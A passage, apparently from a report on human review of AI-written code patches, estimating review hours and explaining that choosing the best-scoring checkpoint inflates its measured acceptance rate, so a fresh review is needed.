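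Including the 300 high-scoring patches, reviewers would have 1,200 patches to read, not counting the planted flaws and human patches. At 50 lines per patch and the usual speed of 200 to 400 lines an hour, this would take 150 to 300 hours. That is a lot of time, but about one or two per cent of what it would take to review a single pass of the training run described at the start.

Developers who audit many checkpoints and keep the one with the highest acceptance rate are again selecting for a high score. With 20 equally good checkpoints and 200 separately reviewed patches for each, the chosen checkpoint's acceptance rate would overstate its quality by more than six percentage points on average. That checkpoint therefore needs a second review on patches that weren't used to choose it.
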